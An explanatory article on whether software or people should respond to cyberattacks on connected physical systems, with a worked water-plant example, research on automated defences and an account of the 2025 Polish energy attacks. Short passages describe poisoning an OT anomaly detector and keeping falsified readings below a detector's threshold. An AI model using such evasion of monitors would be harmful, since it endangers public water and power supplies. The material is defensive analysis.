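# Human oversight and automated responses to cyberattacks on connected physical systems

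## Connected physical systems, attacks on them and ways to respond

In a cyber-physical system, networked software reads sensors and controls physical equipment. Examples now include power grids, water plants, cars, insulin pumps and household boilers. An attack on their software can flood a street or interrupt medical treatment. Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors and controls industrial equipment, as distinct from the information technology (IT) used in offices. The Internet of Things (IoT) is the broader category of physical devices with a network connection, including cameras, locks, pumps and meters.

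Most of this equipment was not originally connected to a network. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, describes how digital controls gradually replaced mechanical ones in engines and other rotating machines because they cost less and performed better. The connections that came with this change also gave outsiders a way in. In July 2026 alone, the US cybersecurity agency CISA observed malicious activity against more than 100 internet-exposed water and wastewater systems, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). Specialists disagree about whether the response to such an attack should come from software, a person, or a physical safeguard that depends on neither.

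### The control loop

A water plant supplies a small town. The plant and its figures are imaginary, but the layout is ordinary. An inlet pump fills a 500 cubic metre storage tank at 100 cubic metres an hour, and a much smaller pump adds chlorine to the incoming water. The town draws about 40 cubic metres an hour. At night the building is empty, and one on-call operator is at home with a phone and a laptop.

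A sensor in a water tank measures the level and sends it to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and commands valves, pumps or motors. The controller compares the reading with its set points, the target values that the operator has entered. It switches the inlet pump on when the level falls to 60 per cent and off when it reaches 90 per cent. The pump is the actuator, the part that changes something physical. It raises the level, the sensor measures the new level, and the loop repeats. NIST gives cycle times for such loops ranging from milliseconds to minutes, and nobody approves each cycle. The operator supervises the loop from a screen that displays levels, flows and alarms and accepts new set points. She can also bypass the networked control system and run the pumps by hand, which is called manual operation.

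Remote access to that screen makes a one-person night shift possible. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *How Hackers Attack Municipal Water Systems*, the United States has about 152,000 public drinking water systems, many with small staffs, and a remote link lets an employee watch a distant tank or receive an alarm after hours. It also lets a vendor diagnose a fault without visiting the site, but an intruder can use the same link.

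### Where AI sits

The controller in the example follows fixed rules. AI is usually added to such rules, and CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with eight other agencies from seven countries, includes a table showing where. The table follows the Purdue model, a widely used scheme that arranges a plant's equipment in levels.

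At level 0, sensors and actuators supply data for training predictive models. At level 1, some modern controllers run small pre-trained models to spot anomalies, balance loads or hold a known safe state. At level 2, the supervisory system for a single process, models check for early signs of equipment trouble and alert the operator. At level 3, which covers the whole site, models forecast maintenance needs and recommend actions. Only levels 4 and 5, the business networks, use large language models, which interpret and generate text, and AI agents, which can start actions without a fresh instruction for each. Both work on business processes, often with data exported from the plant. The entry for those two levels also lists autonomous defence of both IT and OT.

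At the water plant, an anomaly detector might flag a level reading that does not fit the flow. A forecasting model might predict the town's demand so that the pump runs while electricity is cheap, and an agent in the utility's office might summarise logs and draft work orders. CISA and its partners list "established and potential" uses together, so their table shows where AI could be used but not where it already is. They also expect vendors to sell more devices with built-in AI for modifying control. That would put more AI at the lower levels, where a wrong output turns on a pump, whereas the operator can still reject a bad recommendation at level 3.

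### What an attack can do

Suppose an attacker falsifies the level reading so that it sticks at 70 per cent while the pump is running. This has no physical effect at first, because the pump should be running anyway. The effect begins an hour and forty minutes later, when the real level passes 90 per cent and the pump does not stop. The tank then has 50 cubic metres of space left and gains 60 an hour, so it overflows after 50 minutes. Those 50 minutes are the time to harm, which is the time from the start of an attack's physical effect until damage or injury occurs. The screen looks normal throughout. The classic case is Stuxnet, the malware discovered in 2010 that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. *Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race* (2025) describes it as exploiting the gap between the digital picture and the physical process.

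In a false-command attack, the sensor readings are accurate, but the attacker orders the pump to run or the dose to rise. Hammer's *The Password Was Still the Factory Default*, drawing on US Treasury records, reports that attackers got into a control screen in Muleshoe, Texas, in January 2024 and a storage tank overflowed for about 30 to 45 minutes. A slower attack alters the set point. *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (2025) notes that small or gradual changes to it can degrade performance, raise costs or create unsafe conditions. At the example plant, a chlorine target that rises slightly each day would never produce the jump that triggers a simple alarm.

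An attacker can also prevent operators from seeing the state of their equipment. In the attacks of July 2026, intruders locked utilities out of their controllers. FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) describes lost monitoring, in some cases lost control, and reports of flooding and loss of pressure. Low pressure can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. Some utilities issued boil-water notices and switched to sustained manual operation, according to WaterISAC's *CISA Issues Alert Urging Water and Wastewater Utilities to Protect OT* (2026). An attacker may instead hide only some information. FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint advisory with six other US agencies, describes a separate campaign in which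 intruders manipulated displays and disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so that equipment could enter an unsafe state without alerting the operator. At one site, the altered program kept its ordinary functions and overrode only the instructions that held the process within safe limits. At the example plant, such a change would have left the pumps running as usual and the high-level alarm silent.

Where a plant uses AI, CISA and its partners warn that attackers can manipulate the system's data, the model or the software around it to produce wrong outcomes or bypass safety measures. False consumption figures could lead the water plant's forecasting model to schedule too little pumping, and the tank would run low even though every sensor was accurate and every command came from the proper source. An anomaly detector trained on tampered data might classify an attack as normal operation. The July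 2026 attackers did not need such methods because the controllers they reached were open to the internet. TechRadar's *42% of security flaws found across US water equipment have no fix* reports that in November the security firm Securin could still find 791 units of one affected controller model online.

Documented attacks on water plants have done less harm than this catalogue might suggest. *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks* covers 30 incidents, none of which contaminated a water supply, and credits this largely to operators who switched to manual control. But that count predates the pressure losses and boil-water notices of summer 2026, and it concerns a slow process with stored water in reserve.

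### From detection to recovery

A response has five stages. A person or an automated system detects that the plant is behaving abnormally, diagnoses the cause, decides what to do, acts, and restores normal operation. At the water plant, detection might mean noticing that water is flowing in but the measured level is not rising. Diagnosis has to distinguish a broken sensor from a falsified reading, which is often hard because the two can look identical on the screen.

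Time lost at one stage leaves less for the others. *RISK* (2026), a study of industrial vulnerabilities that leave too little time for recovery, points out that better detection alone may not help if the time and control left afterwards are not enough to carry out the recovery procedure. An alarm at minute 45 of the 50 would be accurate but useless to an operator who is half an hour's drive away and has no working remote link.

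Practice is also less orderly than the five stages. In three focus groups for *Cybersecurity Practices in Industrial Automation and Control Systems* (2026), Croatian firms that build and maintain industrial control systems described a response that goes almost straight to recovery. When the owner calls, the firm restores a backup or a system image, which usually works, and seldom looks for the root cause. This restores service but leaves the attacker's way in open, and the backup itself may be bad. The FBI and EPA advise utilities to check backups for malicious logic before restoring them.

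Software can carry out much of this without waiting for a person. An automated response is a defensive action that software takes when it detects a suspected attack. Below are the main actions as they would apply to the example plant, ordered roughly from mild to drastic.

| Action | At the water plant | What it can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Call the on-call operator | Her attention, and her sleep |
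| Block | Refuse a command to raise the chlorine dose tenfold | A genuine order may fail too |
| Isolate | Cut the controller off from the network and let the loop run locally | Remote view and remote control |
| Reset | Restart the controller or the screen computer from a clean copy | Control of the pumps during the restart |
| Substitute a reading | Replace the suspect level with an estimate from the flow meters | Errors in the estimate build up and the pump follows them |
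| Return to simpler control | Drop the forecasting model and go back to the 60 and 90 per cent rule, or to manual operation | Efficiency, or staff hours |
| Shut down | Stop both pumps | The supply, once the tank is empty |

None of these responses works against every attack. Isolation, for instance, keeps an intruder out but doesn't fix controller logic that has already been altered. *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (2026) examines resets closely, using a two-tank plant similar to this one. The defender there can reset a supervisory computer, an industrial process, or every computer in the supervisory and control networks. A reset can itself interrupt operations for a time.

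A false alarm, an alert raised when there is no attack, can lead the plant to suffer the harm listed in the right-hand column for no benefit. In a provoked response, an attacker deliberately triggers a defensive action because the action itself does harm.

### Why a plant is not an office

When an office laptop behaves suspiciously, software can usually disconnect and restart it without serious consequences. According to NIST, rebooting is an acceptable response in IT but may not be in operational technology (OT), where even a moment's downtime can be unacceptable and operators often have to schedule outages days or weeks ahead. IT managers worry first about data, while in OT human safety comes first and protection of the process second. NIST treats any security measure that impairs safety as unacceptable. OT equipment also stays in use for 10 to 15 years or more, compared with three to five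 for IT equipment, and may lack the memory to run modern security software.

Shutting equipment down is therefore not always safe. Stopping the inlet pump with the tank at 60 per cent leaves the town with seven and a half hours of water, and pressure trouble is likely sooner. Stopping only the dosing pump lets undisinfected water into the tank at once. In larger systems, the damage can spread. NIST gives the example of a grid that loses the communications link used for monitoring and control. A large generating unit goes offline, and the imbalance causes a cascade of failures across the network.

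### Four ways to share the decision

Human oversight is a person's ability to understand, approve, stop or reverse what an automated system does. Much of it depends on what happens when the system can't reach anyone. Suppose that at 2 a.m. monitoring software calculates from the flow meters that the level sensor has stuck and the tank has just passed 90 per cent. The tank will overflow in 50 minutes, and the obvious action is to stop the inlet pump.

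Under *prior approval*, often called human in the loop, the software does not stop the pump until the operator agrees. If she sleeps through the call, the tank overflows at ten to three. With *a veto within a fixed time*, the software announces the stop, waits for a set period such as ten minutes, and goes ahead unless she objects. Under *supervision with override*, often called human on the loop, the software stops the pump at two o'clock while she watches, and she can restart it. With *no person in real time*, the software also stops the pump at two, but people are involved only beforehand, when they write the rules, and afterwards, when they read the log.

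If the software was wrong about the sensor, the tank is less full than the software calculated, but the mistake does little harm. The inlet pump starts at 60 per cent, so the tank still holds at least seven and a half hours of supply, which leaves time to restart the pump. But stopping the dosing pump by mistake lets undisinfected water through straight away, and restarting the pump does not bring that water back. An override helps only to the extent that the action can be reversed, so a plant might sensibly put its two pumps under different arrangements.

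The common labels are less precise than these definitions. NIST uses "human in the loop" for a monitoring station where a person interprets the sensor values and no controller acts on them. CISA and its partners use it both for operators who review an AI system's recommendations and for safety thresholds at which people can step in. A buyer therefore can't tell from a vendor's promise of a human in the loop what the pump will do when no one is watching it.

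There are four competing views on how the response to an attack should be controlled. One is that software should respond alone, because an attack can do its damage before a person has understood the alarm. Another is that a person should approve any action with physical effects, because alarms are fallible and a wrong shutdown can hurt people. The third is that software should act at once, but only within limits people have set in advance and with actions they can undo. The fourth is that protection should rely on physical safeguards and manual operation. These safeguards include the safety instrumented system, a separate controller used only to bring a process to a safe state when limits are exceeded, so that safety doesn't depend on sophisticated software or an alert operator.

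## The case for letting machines respond alone

Supporters of fully automatic response argue that much connected equipment runs without an attendant and that attackers can work through it faster than staff can follow. Nobody is at the example water plant at 2 a.m., so getting a person's approval to stop the inlet pump would mean calling an operator's phone, which adds delay when delay does the most harm. Software that stops the pump by itself avoids that delay. Supporters also argue that requiring a person to approve each action adds another way for the response to fail.

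Cazorla, Alcaraz and Lopez (2015), in *Awareness and Reaction Strategies for Critical Infrastructure Protection*, make the case for automatic response in systems such as power and water supply. They argue that attacks are growing faster and more complex, and that a failure in one network can spread to others that depend on it. In their view, a system that only notifies an administrator does nothing to stop an attack, and its main weakness is the delay before a person responds. Giving the administrator a set of prepared actions shortens the delay, but only automatic response removes it. When they reviewed the field, they found that most critical infrastructure had no system that could act against an attack, and that most research went into manual or partly manual responses.

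The case for automated response is stronger when many sites can be attacked at once. In its *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026), CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency response team, describes attacks on at least 30 wind and solar farms in one day and notes that the substations connecting such farms to the grid typically have no staff. A company that relied on people at the equipment would have had to send out 30 crews at once. Household devices get automatic security updates for a similar reason, since their owners may never look for one. Attacks are also becoming more frequent. *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, by Duc Huy Le and Rolf Stadler of the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, cites an industry count in which attacks on OT grew by more than 90 per cent a year between 2019 and 2023. It adds that the main OT security guidelines still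 leave the response largely to human operators.

A machine also applies the same rule at 2 a.m. as at noon. Engineers can therefore test the rule thousands of times in advance, which no utility can do with its night staff. But a flaw in the rule affects every site that uses it, and an attacker who learns the rule can predict the response.

Cazorla and colleagues warn that one incorrect action by an automated component could have catastrophic effects on critical infrastructure, and they require that a response always do less harm than the attack or fault it answers. Most of the systems they reviewed used estimates of harm that were fixed beforehand. At the water plant, such a system would rate stopping the inlet pump as equally harmful whether the tank was full or nearly empty. Software could instead recalculate the harm from the plant's current state, but that is harder to build.

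Hammar (2024), in *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems*, calls it unsustainable to rely on people to decide in real time how to respond to attacks, because the systems they defend have become too complex. He writes about IT systems, where drastic responses are easier to tolerate than in an industrial plant. For example, shutting down infected computers was central to containing the WannaCry malware outbreak in 2017.

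Hammar is just as critical of automatic responses that follow rules written by experts. People make mistakes when configuring such rules and can't keep up as systems grow and change. He proposes software that uses live measurements to calculate when to act and which action best balances stopping the attack against keeping the service running. Researchers have also tried to avoid hand-written rules in industrial plants, in one case using the physics of the process and in another letting software learn from simulated attacks.

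### Replacing a suspect reading with a prediction

An intruder can hide malicious software, but can't damage a physical process without changing it. *Attacks Against Process Control Systems* (Cárdenas, Amin and colleagues, 2011) presents a defence based on that observation. The defence compares each sensor reading with the value that a model of the plant predicts, and does not consider network traffic.

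The model represents the state of the process as a list of numbers, x, and calculates the next state from the present one and the controller's commands, u:

x(k + 1) = A x(k) + B u(k)

Here k is the time step. The matrix A describes how the parts of the process affect one another, B describes how the commands affect them, and C converts the state into the reading each sensor should give. Engineers can estimate such a model from a plant's operating data, and most vendors of industrial controls sell tools to do this.

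Readings never match predictions exactly, so a single mismatch proves little. The software therefore keeps a running sum, S, for each sensor:

S(k) = max(0, S(k − 1) + |reading(k) − prediction(k)| − b)

The sum starts at zero. At each step, the software adds the size of the error and subtracts b, an allowance set slightly above the average error in normal operation. The sum falls back to zero after ordinary errors but climbs if a discrepancy persists. When it exceeds a threshold, τ, the software raises an alarm and gives the controller the prediction instead of the reading. The software switches back to the reading once the sum falls below the threshold.

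Cárdenas and colleagues tested the design on a simplified version of the Tennessee Eastman process, a computer model of a chemical plant that many control researchers use. Two gases react in a vessel to form a liquid. The pressure is normally 2,700 kilopascals (kPa) and must stay below 3,000, because above that the equipment may break or explode. Venting gas lowers the pressure but wastes raw material, so the operator can save money by running close to the limit. If an attacker forges the lowest possible pressure reading, the controller closes the vent valve to raise the pressure, which passes the limit after about 20 hours. In 20 simulated attacks that cut off the sensor's readings instead, the pressure never exceeded 2,900 kPa.

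For the pressure sensor, b was 4.1 and the threshold was 10,000. If an attacker halves the reading, the controller receives 1,350 kPa while the model keeps predicting 2,700. Each step adds about 1,346 to the sum, and the alarm goes off on the eighth step. An error of 5 kPa adds 0.9 a step and would take more than 11,000 steps to trigger the alarm. In a simulation with a halved reading, the software raised the alarm at hour 10.7 and kept the pressure safe. Without the defence, the pressure reached 3,000 kPa at hour 23.2.

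Raising the detection threshold makes false alarms exponentially rarer, but the time to detect an attack grows in proportion to the threshold. The reactor takes at least ten hours to become dangerous, so the researchers chose high thresholds, which still caught attacks within a couple of hours.

When a system acts without human approval, the effect of a false alarm on the process matters a great deal. The researchers found no false alarms in 1,000 simulated 40-hour runs at the chosen thresholds, so they cut the thresholds to a tenth to produce some. This produced between 53 and 106, depending on the sensor. Each time, the controller began to run the reactor on a prediction even though the sensor was working properly. The pressure peaked at 2,794 kPa, compared with 2,757 kPa in the runs without false alarms.

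The researchers also considered an attacker who knew the model and the thresholds and could keep the running sum just below the level that triggered the alarm. The most effective strategy was to begin with tiny falsifications and save the large ones for the end. The software missed these attacks, but at the chosen thresholds the reactor stayed in a safe state. An attacker who tried to do the most damage immediately achieved less, because the sum reached the threshold when the reactor had only begun to respond, and the falsifications then had to shrink.

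These results are good, but the case is favourable. The reactor follows its linear model closely, and Cárdenas and colleagues accept that this kind of response may not suit other processes. Their attacks also only falsify sensor readings. If an intruder moved a valve directly, the reading would be accurate and the prediction wrong. The running sum would still climb, and the software as they describe it would discard the accurate reading. A valve that jammed by accident could have the same effect.

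The reactor is also slow enough that an operator may have time to notice something odd and step in, as the researchers point out. The simulation is therefore better evidence that an automatic response can be safe than that a plant needs one. The researchers describe the substitution as a temporary measure until an operator investigates the alarm, and they estimate that in this plant the operator could take a couple of hours.

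Robles-Durazno, Moradpoor and colleagues at Edinburgh Napier University object in *PLC Memory Attack Detection and Response in a Clean Water Supply System* that the 2011 response works poorly after a false alarm and that nobody had shown it on a real controller. The pressures reported for the reactor don't support the first objection. The second is fair, and the group answered it by writing detection and response into the program of a modern Siemens controller. The controller ran a working model of a town's water supply, with a raised reservoir tank feeding a lower one.

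The attacks on this model altered the part of the controller's memory that stores incoming sensor values. The group tried three remedies: storing the values in a different kind of memory block, switching to another control strategy, and reading the sensor's analogue channel directly. Reading the channel directly clearly improves on the 2011 design because it gives the controller a measurement instead of an estimate. It also needs no separate device that an attacker could tamper with. But the defence can be trusted only if the controller's program can be, and intruders rewrote programs of this kind in the campaign that the FBI and its partners described.

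### Learning when to reset

The reactor defence cannot respond until a reading looks wrong. Le and Stadler want software to act earlier, while an intruder is still moving through the computers that lead to the controllers. They use reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions in a simulation, receives a penalty for each outcome, and adjusts its choices to lower the total. Other researchers had already applied the method to industrial intrusions, but most assumed that the defender could see what the attacker was doing, which Le and Stadler call unrealistic.

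The test network contains three supervisory computers (two operator screens and an engineering workstation), two controllers and two water tanks, all reproduced in software. The intruder starts in the connected office network and tries to disrupt the tanks. Each supervisory computer is in one of five states: not yet found, found, scanned, broken into, or studied well enough that the intruder can operate the controllers from it. Each tank process is either normal or corrupted.

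The software that defends the network, which the KTH researchers call the defender and others call an agent, cannot observe any of this directly. Every 30 seconds it receives six packet counts. One covers traffic between the parts of the network, three cover traffic between each supervisory computer and the office, and two cover traffic between each controller and the supervisory computers. Normal work also produces packets, so a high count may come from an intruder or from an engineer making changes.

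To learn how attacks affect the counts, Le and Stadler attacked the replica for 14 days and recorded 40,000 half-minute periods. They estimate that measuring how the counts vary with every combination of network condition and defensive action would take about 100 million periods, which is about 95 years of recording at the same pace. They therefore measured only how the counts vary with the attacker's current action.

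The best version of the agent keeps 500 guesses about the state of the whole network. In one guess the intruder has only scanned an operator screen, while in another he has broken into the workstation. Every 30 seconds, the software updates each guess using a model of how the intruder behaves and what resets do, then favours the guesses that fit the new packet counts. If 350 of the 500 show the workstation as broken into, the software puts the probability of a break-in there at 70 per cent. A neural network uses these probabilities to decide whether to reset part of the system, all of it or nothing. A reset restarts the machine, renews its credentials and changes its network address, so the intruder loses access.

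The agent learns its priorities from penalty points. It loses 10 points per period for a corrupted tank and 3.5 for a computer that the intruder has fully studied. It also loses 2 points for resetting one computer, 3 for resetting one tank process, and 12 for resetting the whole system. Training ran through 5 million simulated periods, and the agent's strategy settled in about an hour on a laptop processor.

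Le and Stadler also trained two simpler versions that work directly from packet counts, without the 500 guesses. One uses only the latest set of counts and the other uses the last four. As a baseline, they trained an idealised agent that could see the true state of the network and everything the attacker did. Every agent faced three kinds of attacker: one that takes the shortest route to the tanks, one that explores first, and one that avoids recently reset machines.

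The version with 500 guesses came close to the baseline's total cost against every attacker, both in simulation and in 20 trials on the replica. The simpler versions had higher total costs and less consistent results, and four sets of counts tended to work worse than one. In simulation, the best version also beat a fixed rule that resets a component once its expected cost passes a threshold. The best version did somewhat worse on the replica, which the researchers had expected because the simulation is only an approximation.

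The comparison with an all-seeing baseline is impressive for software that works from six numbers. But Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* that the agent also needs a description of the adversary to update its 500 guesses. The researchers tested the agent only against the three attackers used in training, and did not test it on other networks. A real plant would have many more machines, and its intruder might follow none of the three strategies. The model also assumes that attacker and defender act at the same moment and that their actions take effect immediately.

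Le and Stadler leave operational safety to future work, and this gap matters more than the size of the network. None of the six counts measures the water level, so the agent has no information on whether a tank is half full or about to overflow. The penalty for resetting the process is 3 points in either case. At the example water plant, losing control of the pump during a restart might be harmless when the tank is 60 per cent full but cause a spill when it is nearly full.

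The same penalties favour acting on weak evidence. If software followed the fixed rule with a threshold equal to the reset penalty, it would restart a tank process as soon as the probability of corruption passed 30 per cent, when the process is still more likely to be healthy than not. A plant owner could raise the penalty, but would first have to know what an unnecessary reset does to the plant.

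Le and Stadler plan to try the agent on an industrial test system and to add safety constraints there. Pogorelec suggests that in the meantime a utility could use only the probability estimates, to show operators how likely it is that an intruder has broken into each computer. That would need no reinforcement learning, and people would still decide on the reset.

### Automatic protection in the Polish attacks

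A serious attack on energy companies has already tested automatic response. On 29 December 2025, in snow and freezing weather, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, along with a manufacturing company and a large combined heat and power plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers there. The attack was formally attributed to Russia's Federal Security Service in July 2026, according to The Record.

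At the large heat plant, the attackers spread a wiper, a program that destroys data, through the internal network. Antivirus software did not detect it. The plant's endpoint detection and response software, which monitors what programs do on each computer and can stop them, used canary files, which trigger an alert as soon as a program starts to change them. The software blocked the wiper when it started to change these files, although by then it was running on more than 100 machines. The attackers tried a slightly different version later that day, and the software blocked that too.

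This is strong evidence for automatic response, at least on ordinary computers. The wiper overwrote only selected parts of each file, which made it much faster, according to CERT Polska. If an analyst had needed to approve a block on each of 100 machines, the wiper would have kept overwriting files in the meantime. A false alarm would also have done little harm, because it would have stopped a program on an office computer and left the boilers running.

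The protection did not cover everything, even inside that plant. The attackers also overwrote parts of the server disks directly, from outside the servers' usual operating system. The wiper came at the end of a long intrusion. Investigators traced suspicious activity back to March 2025, and within a few months the endpoint software had detected a probable theft of login credentials. Late in the year, somebody was again stealing credentials on the same network. CERT Polska could not confirm that one group was behind all the activity, but the earlier detection did not keep intruders out.

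The wind and solar farms fared worse. The attackers disabled substation controllers and the devices that connect older equipment to the network. In two cases, they also disabled the protective relays that isolate electrical faults. Such equipment may lack the memory to run endpoint software like the heat plant's. The attack seems to have been partly automated, since devices failed in the order of their network addresses. Grid operators lost contact with the farms and could not control them remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity. Some operator-screen computers survived because their administrator passwords differed from the default set at installation and the attackers failed to guess them.

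A reset like the KTH agent's would not have rescued most of these controllers after the attack. In most of the farms, the attackers had corrupted the software the controllers need to start, so the devices kept restarting without becoming usable. A defender would have had to act earlier. At the farms that used another make of controller, recovered logs show scanning and login attempts on 25 December, four days before the damage. The KTH agent is meant to respond at that stage, but a person would also have had time to respond if anyone had been looking at the logs.

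It is hard to judge how much harm the endpoint software prevented. A senior minister said the attacks came "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people, according to The Record, but CERT Polska concluded that the grid would have remained stable even if all 30 farms had stopped generating. The wiper used at the heat plant destroys data and does not operate machinery, so we can't tell from its failure how many homes would otherwise have lost heat.

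Attackers did stop machinery at a second, smaller heat and power plant on the same day. The incident did not become public until August 2026, when CERT Polska published its *Follow-up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*. The attackers got in through a private mobile network that the local grid operator uses to reach remote equipment. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attackers shut down a steam turbine and the system that treats the plant's process water. Recovery began at about 7:30 a.m., while the intruders were still active in the network. The plant supplies heat to roughly 50,000 residents, and its customers did not lose heat or electricity.

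## The case for a person's approval before physical action

Supporters of prior approval accept that software is faster than people and that it can safely block a program on an office computer, as it did at the large Polish heat plant. Stopping a pump or restarting a controller is different, they argue, because it changes a physical process. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A response to an attack acts on a live process, so it can do harm of its own.
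2. Whether the response is safe depends on facts that the software often lacks, such as maintenance under way or demand downstream.
3. Operators have those facts or can get them.
4. Whoever answers for the plant's safety must be able to stop the action.
5. Therefore, a person should approve any response with physical effects before it happens.

These claims are more plausible at some plants than at others. The conclusion is also stronger than the claim about responsibility justifies, because a person can have the power to stop an action without having to approve it.

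### Responses that do harm

In *Cyber Incident Strategy for the Process Industry*, a guest lecture at the Technical University of Darmstadt, Koelemij (2026) argues that responding to a cyberattack on a plant may itself affect the physical process, and that a bad response may make the incident worse. For example, rebooting a controller can be dangerous if the process is in a narrow operating window.

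Koelemij warns that a system restored from a clean backup can be free of malware and still wrong for the plant. If the example water plant installed a dosing pump last month that delivers twice as much chlorine per stroke, and the operator halved the stroke rate to match, an older backup would bring back the old rate and double the dose. Many control systems also save snapshots of their operating state, perhaps every 30 minutes or every hour. In a factory that makes its product in batches, restoring a snapshot could return a controller to an earlier step, and it might add an ingredient that is already in the vessel.

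Hardly anyone disputes that responses can do harm, and even Cazorla and colleagues, who favour automatic response, warn of it. The danger exists whether a person or software responds. Koelemij directs much of his criticism at response teams who isolate or reboot equipment without checking what depends on it, and people also carry out the response at the Croatian firms that restore a backup as soon as the owner calls. Waiting also has physical effects, because levels and pressures keep changing while somebody decides. The risk of a harmful response is therefore a reason to check before acting, but it favours a human decision only if a person can check better than software can.

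### Facts the software lacks

Stopping the inlet pump by mistake is less safe during a fire. The tank's 300 cubic metres would normally last seven and a half hours, but if firefighters are drawing 110 cubic metres an hour from the hydrants, the town's total demand is 150 cubic metres an hour and the supply lasts two hours. The outlet flow meter would register the extra water. Software could not determine from the meter alone whether the cause was a fire, a burst main or a falsified reading, but the operator may know because the fire service has called her.

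Maintenance can also look like an attack. A technician who disconnects the level sensor to clean it can leave the screen showing a constant value, much as an attacker would. Koelemij lists the innocent explanations that a team should consider for any anomaly, including equipment failure, maintenance, an operator's action and an approved change to the automation. If none of them fits, the team should treat the anomaly as possible interference until someone understands it. He adds that an unexplained anomaly does not automatically require a shutdown.

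A utility could give its software some of this information by connecting it to the maintenance schedule. That would prevent some false alarms, but the schedule covers only planned work, and an intruder able to edit it could disguise an attack as maintenance.

Sometimes an operator can find out whether a command is genuine only by asking another person. Suppose a water utility receives a command late one evening, from an engineer's account, to raise the chlorine target by half. The account is valid and the new target is within the permitted range. Engineers sometimes raise the dose after repairing a broken main, so the command may be genuine. An operator can phone the engineer and ask. Huang and Zhu (2023), in *An Introduction of System-Scientific Approaches to Cognitive Security*, include understanding other people's intent among the abilities that make humans irreplaceable in cyber-physical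 systems, and they think automation should support people in these systems.

The phone call is vulnerable because, as Huang and Zhu also describe, people tend to defer to authority, and attackers exploit this by posing as system administrators or security experts. The operator should therefore call a number she already has, not one that came with the request. Software could send the engineer a confirmation request instead, but the decision would still wait for a person's answer.

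An automated-only design can also bypass change control, the procedure by which staff request, review and record any change to a plant's settings or programs. If software changes a set point overnight and leaves no usable record, the day shift may mistake the new value for an intruder's work or reverse it without knowing the reason for it. Software can enforce parts of the procedure very well, such as refusing any change that has no approved request, but judging whether a request makes sense is harder to automate. An engineer might notice that a test of the high-level alarm is requested for a night when the tank will be nearly full.

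Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, argue that AI can handle the kinds of variation found in its training data but struggles with surprises nobody modelled. It may then fail to act, fall back on a rigid routine, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically. If an intruder kept returning through a vendor's remote link, Le and Stadler's agent could only reset again or wait, while the operator could call the vendor, or drive to the plant and unplug the link.

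Sharma and Pursiainen report no trial to support their argument, and they concede that stress, information overload and bias impair human judgement in a crisis. Water plant operators who switched to manual control deserve much of the credit for the lack of contamination in the 30 incidents mentioned earlier. Because those operators took over the equipment themselves, their success is stronger evidence for keeping capable people available than it is that people make good decisions when software prompts them to approve an action.

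### A detector trained on summer demand

Software can also misinterpret accurate data. A model becomes less accurate when conditions move away from those in its training data, a problem called model drift.

Suppose a vendor trained the water plant's anomaly detector on readings from June to August, when the town drew 40 cubic metres an hour. With the inlet pump running, the tank gained 60 cubic metres an hour and took two and a half hours to rise from 60 to 90 per cent full. In January, people aren't watering their gardens, and the town draws only 25 cubic metres an hour. The tank now gains 75 cubic metres an hour and makes the same rise in two hours. The detector flags this as a possible falsified reading because the level is rising a quarter faster than expected.

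If the detector can act alone, it might replace the reading with an estimate based on summer demand, much as the reactor defence of Cárdenas and colleagues replaced suspect readings with predictions. The pump would run for two and a half hours, and the tank would reach 97.5 per cent. The estimate would also be wrong while the tank emptied, so the pump would restart when the estimate fell to 60 per cent but the real level was still about 79 per cent. The tank would overflow during that second filling, less than eight hours after the substitution began, with no attacker involved.

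If prior approval were required, the detector could not replace the reading until the operator agreed. The operator could see that the outlet meter shows 25 cubic metres an hour and remember that demand drops every winter. She could then reject the substitution, switch the detector off and leave the pump on its ordinary 60 and 90 per cent rule. The town would have water throughout, and the vendor could retrain the detector on a full year of data.

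A careful vendor would have included winter data from the start, and a simple comparison with the outlet meter would have caught the error without a person. But changes that aren't seasonal, such as a new housing estate or a larger pump, could mislead the detector in the same way, and someone has to recognise that the plant has changed.

Approval also does not help with attacks that a drifting model misses, because the operator receives no request when the software classifies an attack as normal. If the vendor makes the detector more tolerant to stop the winter alarms, an attacker can falsify the level by a larger amount before the detector reacts.

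### Whether the operator can get the facts

At 2 a.m. the water plant's operator is at home, looking at a screen that an attacker may control. Koelemij considers this the most difficult case, because displayed values can look stable while the physical process moves towards danger. He recommends that staff find out whether the process is actually stable, if necessary by sending someone to look at the equipment. At the example plant, that could mean half an hour's drive. CISA and its partners similarly advise training staff to check an AI system's output against other evidence, including separate temperature or voltage readings and their own senses.

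Koelemij also wants four kinds of specialist to assess an incident together. Security staff would investigate the network, and process operators would keep the plant safe. Process safety specialists would identify the relevant hazards and safeguards, and automation engineers would judge whether the controls and displays can still be trusted. A refinery may have all four on site or on call, but at night a small water utility has one person, who may never have investigated a cyberattack.

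The claim that operators have the facts, or can get them, is strongest at large, permanently staffed sites. It is weak at the unstaffed substations that connected the Polish wind and solar farms to the grid, where nobody was present to look at the equipment. Operators may also start approving actions out of habit, or take longer to decide than the physical process allows. A utility that relies on approval therefore has to pay for someone to be awake, for a source of information outside the network under attack, and for a way to reach the people who know what work is under way.

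### What nine security agencies advise

In December 2025, CISA and eight partner agencies published guidance that supports much of this case. It advises operators to limit AI's active control of operational technology without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and the delays that AI systems can introduce, but it does not call for a ban. A summary of the guidance by the NSA (2025), one of the partner agencies, recommends including a person in critical decisions.

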